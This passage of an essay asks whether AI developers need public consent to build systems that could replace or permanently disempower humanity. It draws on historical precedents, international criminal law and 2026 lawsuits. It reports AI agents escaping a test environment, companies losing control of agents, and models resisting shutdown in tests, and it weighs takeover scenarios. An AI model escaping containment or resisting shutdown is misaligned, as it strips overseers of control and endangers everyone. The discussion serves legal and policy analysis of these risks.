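Cowen's thought experiment also depends on someone being left to look back. The people who would readily choose the press are heirs of those who lived through its wars. Thierer's rule similarly depends on people still being around, and in charge, when the problems appear. Cowen concludes from his "radical agnosticism" about AI that society should go ahead with it, but the same agnosticism could as easily support holding back. In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander rejects the step from not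 knowing what will happen to assuming that it will be fine. Alexander put the risk of existential catastrophe at 33%, so he too thought that things would probably go well.

### Winner's comparison with legislation

The political theorist Langdon Winner thinks society was wrong to adopt so many technologies without debate. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), he argues that a new technology can determine how people work, travel and communicate for generations, much as a law or the founding of a state can, and so deserves the same careful attention.

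One of Winner's examples is Cyrus McCormick II, who spent about $500,000 on new molding machines for his Chicago factory in the mid-1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had achieved his goal of eliminating the union by replacing the skilled men who organized it with unskilled workers who operated the machines.

Nobody planned the social effects of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner argues that a machine can change a community as thoroughly as a law would, whether or not anybody intends it.

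People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and they lose that freedom as money, equipment and habits build up around the first decision. Brown (2007) argues in *Can technologies represent their publics?* that the rewards and penalties meant to hold engineers accountable arrive after they have built a technology, when early design choices have already narrowed the options.

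The comparison with law has limits, because a law binds people who dislike it, whereas people can choose not to buy most products. A legislature also couldn't debate every gadget. Winner, as quoted by Brown, asked only that planning be open "to as great an extent as possible" to those who will live with the results. Brown thinks people can leave a good deal to experts, as long as the public can take part, criticize them and hold them to account.

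In 1972, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a modest agency that studied new technologies, but stopped funding it after the 1994 election. *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021) proposes reviving it with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts, perhaps with members chosen at random. These councils could question an AI company, but they would represent only Americans.

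Replacing humanity fits Winner's comparison better than his own examples do, because nobody could decline it and no later legislature could repeal it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) already applies the comparison to commercial AI, and argues that private firms are making constitutional decisions behind closed doors. Replacement would be harder to change than most constitutions, which include a procedure for amendment.

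### Five tests for a precedent

The more closely a past technology resembles the replacement of humanity, the more useful it is as a precedent. Five questions are relevant to whether developers need permission: whether people can undo the change, whether people survive who can object to it and correct it, how fast it spreads, whether anyone can opt out, and whether its makers aimed to displace people.

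| Case | Can people undo it? | Do people survive who can correct it? | How fast does it spread? | Can anyone opt out? | Was displacing people the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Not with today's population | Yes, but not in every group | Over thousands of years | For a long time | Sometimes, in conquests |
| Printing | Hardly | Yes | Over decades | Yes, at first | No |
| Industrialization | Only in part | Yes | Over decades | Seldom for long | Sometimes, as at McCormick's factory |
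| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Research yes; an escaped microbe perhaps not | Yes | Over years, between laboratories | Neighbors couldn't | No |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Not for the children | Yes | Over generations | The children couldn't | No |
| Ocean fertilization, 2012 | Nobody could retrieve the iron | Yes | Within weeks | Other coastal communities couldn't | No |
| Mirror bacteria (hypothetical) | Probably not | Perhaps not | Unknown | Probably not | No |
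| Ordinary AI adoption | Mostly, so far | Yes | Over months or years | In part, at a cost | Sometimes, of workers |
| AI replacement through extinction | No | No | In days or over generations | No | Yes in version A, no in version B |
| Permanent handover to AI | No | They survive but can't correct it | Possibly at once | No | Yes, of human control |

The second test matters most, because survivors can compensate victims, punish wrongdoers and behave differently next time, even after a change they can't reverse. The last test has little bearing on how dangerous a technology is, but it affects what people can blame its makers for.

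Speed matters because societies need time to adapt. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, cites an estimate that the upheaval of the Reformation, which printing helped spread, took 131 years to settle. A terrible number of people died in that time, but later generations could still work out how Catholics and Protestants might live side by side.

A handover to AI might be permanent in a way that no earlier conquest or constitution has been. Rulers have always died, and their successors have forgotten or rejected what they wanted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, whatever values they pursue. That could protect a democracy as well as a tyranny.

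### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. This recombinant DNA could lead to new medicines, but some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people.

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July they published a letter asking colleagues to suspend recombinant DNA work until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

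At the conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, about 150 scientists agreed to resume most of the research, with stronger containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The epidemics people had feared did not happen, and the technique now produces most of the world's insulin.

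Asilomar shows that researchers can stop promising work before anyone has been hurt, though they did it mostly without the public. Lawyers and journalists attended, but Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an elite group. The public took part later, at a more local level. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. A board of residents that included a nurse and an engineer studied the question for months, then let the research go ahead with extra safeguards.

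A few scientists could pause their research without permission, even though a few developers need permission to proceed, because the pause left the decision open. Anyone who thought the pause foolish could argue for ending it, and the scientists ended most of it within a year. Still, it had drawbacks for those who called it. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Berg told a television interviewer in 1977 that the pause had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would do the same again.

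The scientists also had an easier task than AI companies would. Most depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines, and no company stood to lose a lot of money by waiting.

### Acting alone: edited babies and iron in the Pacific

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had altered the CCR5 gene in the embryos, hoping to make the girls resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. Doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child, and nobody knew what else the edits might do. The girls may pass the changes on to their own children.

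In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, the biophysicist who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practicing medicine illegally. It also found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. One team did what nearly everyone else in the field had refused to do, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect. But the damage was limited to a few children, and the courts and legislature could still respond. His prison sentence may deter other scientists, but if AI developers let their systems replace humanity, no people would be left to punish them.

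The other case is harder to judge. In July 2012, a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett, in western Canada, put about 100 tons of iron sulfate into the ocean west of the Haida Gwaii islands. Iron feeds plankton, and the company hoped to create a bloom that would feed young salmon and to sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide the plankton absorbed. Satellites recorded a large bloom, but scientists disagreed about whether it helped the salmon, and the company had not collected enough data to settle the question.

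Unlike He, the company had asked some of the people affected. The villagers had voted to lend it more than two million dollars. But a village can't consent for everyone who uses the Pacific, and the council representing the whole Haida Nation did not support the project. The Canadian government investigated, and in 2013 the parties to the main treaty on dumping at sea adopted an amendment to regulate ocean fertilization, which would bind them only once two-thirds had accepted it.

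An AI company's board would have less justification for releasing a superintelligent system than Old Massett had for its ocean experiment. The villagers voted, their plankton bloom faded, and other countries could react. Even a vote by the company's employees or shareholders would not authorize the release, just as the village's vote did not authorize an experiment on the ocean.

### Mirror life

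Biologists are now trying to prevent a danger that more closely resembles replacement. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known life uses the same form for each basic type. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Few natural predators could digest them. Once loose, the bacteria might spread through much of the world and kill on an enormous scale. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the issue.

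Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. Some of the scientists who believe it is possible want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Kate Adamala, a biologist who signed a warning about mirror life, had been working toward a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks.

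Mirror bacteria could fail the first four tests, which makes them a much better comparison for superintelligence than the printing press. Scientists who take the danger seriously want researchers to stay well short of creating these bacteria, rather than let each laboratory estimate the risk and decide for itself whether to proceed. Researchers can still keep many of the benefits, because mirror versions of individual molecules can't reproduce and might make useful medicines. AI researchers who want to build narrow tools instead of superintelligence suggest a similar compromise.

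Restraint is easier with mirror life than with AI, because mirror life is still decades away and little money is at stake. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that almost everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea, while AI developers have no such agreement about superintelligence. Yet Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that even mirror life is proving hard to prevent. Scientists still have to decide where to draw the line between useful mirror chemistry and work that would make a mirror organism possible.

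### Every generation gives way to another

Hanson objects that replacement happens all the time. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that AIs are literally humanity's descendants. He says that for at least ten thousand years, people have passed on what shapes their behavior mostly through culture rather than DNA. He adds that developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as humor, friendship and respect for law, which those AIs will pass on to later AIs. He considers it an evolutionary mistake to fear such descendants because they seem strange.

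Hanson adds that human descendants would not keep their ancestors' values either. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. If that pace rises more than fiftyfold in the next century, as he expects, people may live to see younger generations hold all the power and have values that appall them. He asks how sure anyone can be that those humans would be kinder to the old than AIs would.

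This is a good reply to anyone who wants today's values to last forever, and it makes very rapid change worrying even without AI. But calling AIs "descendants" doesn't settle what developers may do. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson accepts that a computer virus, or even a kicked pebble that hits other pebbles, leaves descendants in his sense, though not very valuable ones. Nobody has to make room for a virus because of that. Natural selection may favor creatures that indulge their descendants, but that doesn't establish what people owe one another.

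Ordinary succession between generations also passes the tests that replacement fails. Old and young people live alongside each other, argue and vote, and parents can refuse to give up their homes. The essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist* accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. It contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas that grow wise and good, and the llamas then peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Ancestry wouldn't excuse human grandchildren who planned to sterilize their grandparents' generation or strip it of every right.

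### Peoples who did not survive earlier changes

The table's reassuring answers for farming and industry describe humanity as a whole, but many peoples fared much worse. Ancient DNA suggests that farmers who reached Britain about 6,000 years ago almost entirely replaced the hunter-gatherers there. After 1492, conquest and disease killed most of the people of the Americas. For people who lost their language, family and country, the change was irreversible and impossible to opt out of, as AI succession would be, and the newcomers often meant to take the land.

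That objection is correct, and it survives all five tests. Replacement has happened before on a smaller scale. But that precedent is a poor defense of doing it again, because most people now regard the conquest of the Americas as a great wrong, committed partly by men who were sure they were bringing something better. Survivors and outsiders recorded those crimes, and the victims' descendants still press for land and apologies. If AI caused human extinction, however, no human community would be left to record the crime or seek redress.

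### Whether caution favors the status quo

Requiring permission makes it easier to keep things as they are, which can be harmful. Hanson points out that the public saw a vivid picture of a nuclear future fifty years ago and in effect rejected it. He fears people will stop AI, then the next big change, until progress ends. Thierer also cites nuclear power as an industry that excessive precaution nearly destroyed. Cowen adds that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to stay in it.

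These are strong objections to demanding a worldwide vote on every invention, but they are weaker when a mistake would leave nobody able to correct it. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer sees more reason for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He is still alarmed by the rush to regulate AI, and a 10% chance of extinction isn't "highly probable". But requiring high probability seems too strict when someone else could die. If someone were about to put one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spin the cylinder and fire at a neighbor, the neighbor would probably survive, but nobody would wait for the risk to rise before taking the gun away.

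Cowen is right that the world will change whatever people decide about superintelligence. But some changes are harder to reverse than others, and people can reverse a decision to wait.

Precautions against AI succession could also fail the tests. Hanson warned in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* that stopping every team from creating descendants with unapproved values would require global control. A world authority that monitored every computer and that nobody could remove would also take the future out of most people's hands, but a limit on the largest training runs would not if legislatures could later lift it.

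### Ordinary uses of AI

Most AI products are much more like printing and industrialization than like replacing humanity. A hospital that dislikes its scheduling software can cancel the contract. A company doesn't need everyone's consent to sell a translation program, just as a printer didn't need it to sell a dictionary. Samuel similarly separates narrow tools from the attempt to build a general machine that surpasses people.

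Ordinary AI can still do harm. It spreads much faster than the printing press did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Industrialization shows that harm from ordinary technology can last for decades. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes about three decades before the 1840s when British productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but the Luddites, who broke machines in protest, never numbered more than the low thousands. Their small number is weak evidence that the other workers consented, since people could be hanged for breaking machines. Later generations won factory laws, unions and the vote, and through them a larger share of the gains.

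People can correct the harms of AI in the same way only while they still have that kind of power, and they would lose it in the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. So a hospital's software purchase that raises no question of consent today could raise one later, if every hospital has by then dismissed everyone who knew how to run the wards without the software.

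## What crime deliberately ending humanity would be

No treaty in force specifically makes it a crime to kill every human being. The five board members in the earlier example could still face charges under laws written for smaller atrocities, depending on what they intended and whether anyone died.

The most relevant treaty is the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court. The court can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (International Criminal Court, 2021). War crimes require an armed conflict, and only people who direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression, so a company's directors would mainly risk charges of genocide and crimes against humanity. Under Article 22, judges must read every definition strictly and resolve ambiguities in favor of the accused. A prosecutor therefore can't argue that killing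 everyone must count as genocide because it is even worse than genocide.

### Genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 and Article 6 of the Rome Statute both define genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. Political movements, social classes and the human species are not protected groups.

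The board in version A, which wants humanity to die out, would kill Danes and Buddhists along with everyone else, but not because they were Danish or Buddhist. In 2004, in the case of former minister Eliézer Niyitegeka, appeals judges at the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda held that the words "as such" in the definition of genocide distinguish mass murder from crimes in which the killer targets people because of their nationality, race, ethnicity or religion. On that reading, version A would be mass murder but not genocide.

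The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of more than 1.5 million people in Cambodia in the 1970s. In 2018 a UN-backed tribunal convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese minority, and also convicted one of them of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim people. The tribunal treated the killing of other Cambodians as a crime against humanity.

A prosecutor could answer that killing everyone destroys every protected group on Earth. It would be strange if someone who murdered all Danes could escape a charge of genocide by proving that he also murdered all Swedes. The Danes' deaths are also necessary to the board's plan in version A, which fails if they survive. This is a good argument that the board intends to destroy the Danes, but a weaker one that it intends to destroy them "as such", because their being Danish plays no part in the plan. Article 22 gives defendants the benefit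 of the doubt, so the board would probably have a defense.

The defense would fail if the plan singled out a people. Suppose the board told its system to kill the people of one nation first because the directors expected that nation to resist most effectively. The directors would then be targeting people for their nationality, even if they meant to kill everyone else later.

The board in version B doesn't intend to destroy any group, and the board in version C, which hands over power permanently, doesn't intend to kill or injure anyone. A board that secretly made everyone infertile would be imposing measures to prevent births, but a prosecutor would again have to show that it targeted particular groups as such.

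### Crimes against humanity

Version A fits the definition of crimes against humanity much better. Article 7 covers murder, extermination and other serious acts when someone commits them as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population", knowing of the attack. The victims needn't belong to a protected group, and the attack needn't be military. Extermination includes deliberately depriving people of food or medicine to destroy part of a population, so it would also cover a board that set out to starve people by giving their farmland to machines. But there would be no attack if people freely decided to have fewer children.

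The most contested requirement is that the attack follow a "State or organizational policy". The board's vote would be a policy, but judges have disagreed about what counts as an organization. In the court's 2010 decision on the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, a majority of the judges thought a private group could qualify if it could carry out a widespread or systematic attack. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented, arguing that the group had to resemble a state. The judges who convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in 2014 also rejected that requirement, and asked whether the group had enough resources and coordination to carry out the attack.

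By that standard, a company that could build a system able to kill everyone would easily qualify. Kaul's view might exclude it because companies don't normally govern territory or command troops. If a lone employee stole the system and released it to end humanity, the act would not be a crime against humanity on either view, because no organization's policy would be behind it.

Version C is the hardest to fit into any category. Enslavement means exercising the powers of an owner over a person, and a government that people can't remove doesn't necessarily own them. Persecution means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of their group's identity, but this board treats everyone alike. Article 7 also covers "other inhumane acts", but only those that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. If the system rules gently and meets no resistance, the five directors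 could permanently end human self-government without committing any crime the court can try.

### Why a 10% risk is probably not an international crime

Version B risks mass death, but the Rome Statute generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The board in version B hopes that nobody will die and thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody will.

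The court's judges at first disagreed about whether this wording could include recklessness. In 2007, judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese warlord, held that intent could include foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. Two years later, judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, rejected this reading because the article refers to a consequence that "will" occur, not one that may. In 2014, the appeals judges in Lubanga's case settled on a standard of "virtual certainty".

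This standard would cover the board in the earlier example that knew its computers' waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable, even though it didn't want anyone to die. It excludes version B, and it would probably also exclude a board that put the chance of extinction at 60% and sincerely hoped to avoid it. But a board that released a system to kill everyone would have the required intent even if it gave the plan only a 10% chance of success.

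Under an exception in Article 28, a civilian superior can be guilty of failing to control subordinates after consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated they were committing crimes or about to commit them. This standard is closer to recklessness, but the exception would hardly help a prosecutor in version B, because the court can try only human beings and it is hard to see how an AI system could count as a subordinate who commits crimes. The exception might apply to a chief executive who ignored clear signs that employees were planning version A without the board's knowledge.

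### Who could face trial

The International Criminal Court can act if a crime occurs on a member state's territory or the accused is a citizen of a member state. The United States is not a member, but a system released in San Francisco would also kill people in countries that are. In 2018 the court's judges ruled that it had jurisdiction over the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member. A prosecutor could use similar reasoning against American directors. The UN Security Council can also refer cases involving non-members to the court, though the United States could veto a referral.

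Catching the accused would be harder. Defendants must normally be present at trial, and the United States, which has imposed sanctions on the court's officials, would be unlikely to hand over American executives. The court must also leave the case to any country with jurisdiction that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The court tries only individuals, so the company couldn't be a defendant.

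Those individuals could include people outside the board. Under Article 25, a person is guilty of assisting a crime if they help "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by supplying the means. A chip supplier that only wanted to be paid might lack that purpose. But the article also covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing what the group intends. If the supplier's managers learned that the board in version A planned to exterminate humanity and kept delivering chips, they could be guilty on that basis.

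A British military court in Hamburg tried a comparable supplier in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a firm that sold Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that the SS used in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Tesch said he had sold it to kill lice and other pests and knew nothing about the murders. The court's legal adviser said the prosecution had to prove that the SS had used the gas to kill Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and both were hanged. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician, after the adviser questioned whether someone in his position could have influenced the supply.

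The case shows that an ordinary product and a commercial motive are no defense for a supplier who knows the buyer's plan. It is of little use in prosecuting those who supply the board in version B, because the board isn't committing a crime under the Rome Statute that they could assist. Whether they would be morally complicit is a separate question.

Public advocates of succession would also be outside the court's reach. Article 25 makes incitement a separate offense only for genocide, so an essayist who urged companies in general to end humanity would probably not be guilty of anything. Someone who ordered a particular company to do it, or persuaded one that then tried, could be guilty.

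### Negotiations on a new treaty

Crimes against humanity still have no treaty of their own, though genocide has had one since 1948. The UN General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to begin formal negotiations on one after five years of deadlock, according to *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026). A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again in April 2027. The International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the Crimes Against Humanity Convention* puts the main conference in 2028 and 2029.

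Governments had until April 30, 2026, to suggest changes to the draft treaty. *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 proposed amendments. A UN committee discussed the negotiations in October, and that month *Hope* (Sadat and Radhakrishnan, 2026) urged supporters to work even harder for a strong treaty.

The draft's definition of the crime comes almost entirely from the Rome Statute, including the policy requirement, so it wouldn't cover version B either. It would help against version A mainly by obliging countries to prevent these crimes and to prosecute or extradite suspects. Countries would also be expected to make companies liable where their legal systems allow it. But the conference may not finish until 2029, and governments would then have to ratify the result.

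### Omnicide and ecocide

In the early 1980s the American philosopher John Somerville called nuclear war "omnicide", arguing that "war" was the wrong word for something that could leave no survivors. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes making omnicide, defined as the intentional destruction of humanity, a crime distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. The paper argues that a convention is urgent because new technologies could let many states and private groups cause extinction on their own.

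A crime of omnicide would remove the argument about protected groups, and it could cover an employee acting alone if its drafters left out the policy requirement. It would mostly duplicate the crime of extermination for version A. Because the proposed crime requires intent, it would not cover version B, which is closer to what AI developers say they are doing.

Ecocide, the destruction of the environment, has a lower standard of intent. The idea dates from the Vietnam War. In June 2021 an expert panel chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow proposed adding the crime to the Rome Statute (Mackintosh, 2021, *200 Words to Save the Planet*). The panel defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of "a substantial likelihood" of severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term. "Wanton" means recklessly disregarding damage that would be clearly excessive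 compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime to the International Criminal Court's members in 2024.

A company that knowingly risked covering the planet with data centers might meet this definition, although the panel didn't say what probability counts as substantial. But if an engineered disease killed only humans, forests and fish might thrive, and there might be no ecocide. The definition is more useful as evidence that international lawyers are willing to consider a crime based on risk. One contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* objects that even with the new crime, the court couldn't try the companies mainly responsible.

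### McKinnon's crime of endangering humanity

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed a crime called postericide, which *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is near extinction in this sense when a process is under way that would quickly reduce the population, or kill everyone within a short time, if it continued. A small population alone is not enough. Someone commits postericide by starting such a process or making it worse.

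McKinnon compares the offense to drunk driving. A prosecutor only has to prove that the driver's blood alcohol was above the limit, not that the driver nearly hit someone. Similarly, a court could convict a company's leaders for a sufficiently dangerous type of conduct, even if no disaster followed. National laws contain many offenses like this, but McKinnon knows of no precedent for a crime of endangerment in international law.

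The philosopher Larry May argued that an international crime must normally target people as members of some group smaller than humanity, which would exclude postericide. McKinnon replies that widespread violations of basic rights are serious enough to be international crimes whoever the victims are. Her case rests on the damage to people's security, because nobody can rely on their rights while a process that could end humanity is under way. So she doesn't need to show that a universe without humans would be worse.

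Version A would be postericide, and the reckless form of the crime seems designed for cases like version B. However, McKinnon describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible, and the board in version B might sincerely believe that the benefits justify a 10% risk. Criminal codes usually avoid this loophole by letting the court decide whether the risk was justified, and a law against postericide would need to do the same.

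Version C would not be postericide, because nobody would be in danger of dying. McKinnon accepts that a tyrannical world government could damage human security on a similar scale, but she treats that as a separate wrong. A law against permanent handover would have to protect both people's lives and their power to govern themselves.

### Proving the danger

Critics could call postericide too vague to be a crime, since people must be able to know in advance what the law forbids. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit because they have records of thousands of crashes, but they have no such records for human extinction, and experts disagree widely about the danger from AI.

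McKinnon answers that people can often tell that an action makes a disaster more likely without knowing by how much. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks people should ignore exact probabilities when three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. It must also be reasonably likely, because people understand how it would happen and the conditions for it are accumulating. And preventing it must not be too burdensome.

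Climate change meets the second condition fairly well, and both of McKinnon's detailed examples concern the climate. AI is a harder case, and she places it among the dangers with much less evidence or reliable theory behind them. A defense lawyer could therefore argue that nobody understands the process well enough. The prosecution would have to show that the danger was more than speculation, perhaps by citing tests in which models escaped or resisted shutdown.

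The board's own records could be the best evidence. If the minutes in version B recorded a 10% chance of extinction, the directors could hardly say they were unaware of it. But such a law might encourage companies to stop writing down their estimates. McKinnon also worries that powerful people might hide their dangerous projects, making the danger worse. She accepts, too, that creating the new crime could weaken an already fragile system of international law.

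Legislators could avoid much of this by forbidding specific conduct, such as training a system above a certain level of capability without a license. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the company had done what the law forbids. Legislators would still have to set the threshold without reliable statistics, but they would do so once and in public, rather than leaving it to judges after the event.

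### A crime that no court would survive to try

If version A succeeds, there will be no judges, prosecutors or prisons. A life sentence can't deter someone who expects everyone, including himself, to be dead. To be of any use, the law has to apply before the release has killed everyone.

Article 25 of the Rome Statute punishes attempts, in which a person takes a "substantial step" that begins to carry out a crime, but the crime fails for reasons outside their control. If the board in version A ordered the release and an engineer cut the power in time, the directors could be guilty of attempted extermination. But anyone who completely and voluntarily gives up the plan is not liable for the attempt, which gives a director who has doubts a reason to stop.

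A substantial step may come dangerously late, because the board could spend years designing a lethal system before starting to release it. The Genocide Convention makes conspiracy to commit genocide punishable even before anyone acts on the agreement, but the Rome Statute contains no general crime of conspiracy. National laws go further. American law, for example, forbids developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or conspiring to do so, even if nobody releases it. A similar law could forbid building an AI system for the purpose of killing or permanently disempowering people.

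That would deal with version A, but the directors in version B don't think they are preparing a crime. Only a law against creating the danger itself can stop them in time. This is the best argument for McKinnon's proposal, or for a licensing law with criminal penalties, even though the risk is hard to measure.

### Murder and endangerment under national law

National criminal law already covers more than international law does. If the board in version A tried and failed to kill everyone, prosecutors in many countries could charge its members with attempted murder or conspiracy to murder. They wouldn't need to prove that the victims belonged to any group or that the company was an organization in the court's sense.

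The board in version B could also be guilty of murder if people died. Many American states treat a killing as murder if the killer showed extreme indifference to human life, even if he didn't want anyone dead. In 1946 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a teenager named Malone, who had loaded one cartridge into a revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, not expecting it to fire.

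This would matter most if the system killed some people before others managed to stop it. If the release killed nobody, there would be no murder, and attempted murder generally requires an intent to kill. Prosecutors might then charge reckless endangerment, which in many states means recklessly exposing another person to a risk of death or serious injury. That offense is often only a misdemeanor, which is far too minor a charge for endangering everyone on Earth.

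*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post whose author isn't a lawyer, considers whether an endangerment charge could succeed. The usual examples of endangerment involve familiar dangers, such as shooting into the air or building a bridge with poor materials. American courts are reluctant to speculate about ways of killing people that have never killed anyone. The author thinks a prosecutor could point to deaths that AI has already contributed to, and that a case could succeed if the risks were widely acknowledged. That seems optimistic, because a chatbot's part in a suicide shows that AI can be harmful but is little evidence of whether a future system would exterminate humanity.

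US law forbids conspiring to overthrow the government by force, but this may again not cover Version C, because a system that took power by making itself indispensable might never use force.

### The California lawsuits of November 2026

Civil courts can order a company to stop before anyone dies, without finding that its directors are criminals. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

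The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that lets people sue over unfair or unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or comfort.

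Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The remarks help to show that the executives knew of a danger, but they don't show how large it is. The escape is more useful in court because it has already happened and judges can examine it.

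The nonprofits must first show they can bring the case. California law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, in a case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted that diverting staff time could be enough. But the companies can argue that the law was never meant to let a judge shut down an industry's research, or that legislators should decide this. By November 13 no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

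Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, which nobody yet knows how to verify.

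California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI within a week of the nonprofits' suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the July attack and similar incidents. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, failed to monitor its agents and has admitted losing control of them more than 80 times. Bonta accepts that AI could bring great benefits if companies develop it safely. His case is easier to prove than the nonprofits' because a judge could order better containment without deciding how likely extinction is.

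Lawsuits for damages are less suited to this danger. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime, a victim should be able to take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This could make companies more careful about accidents that leave survivors, but no company could pay for a disaster close to extinction. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

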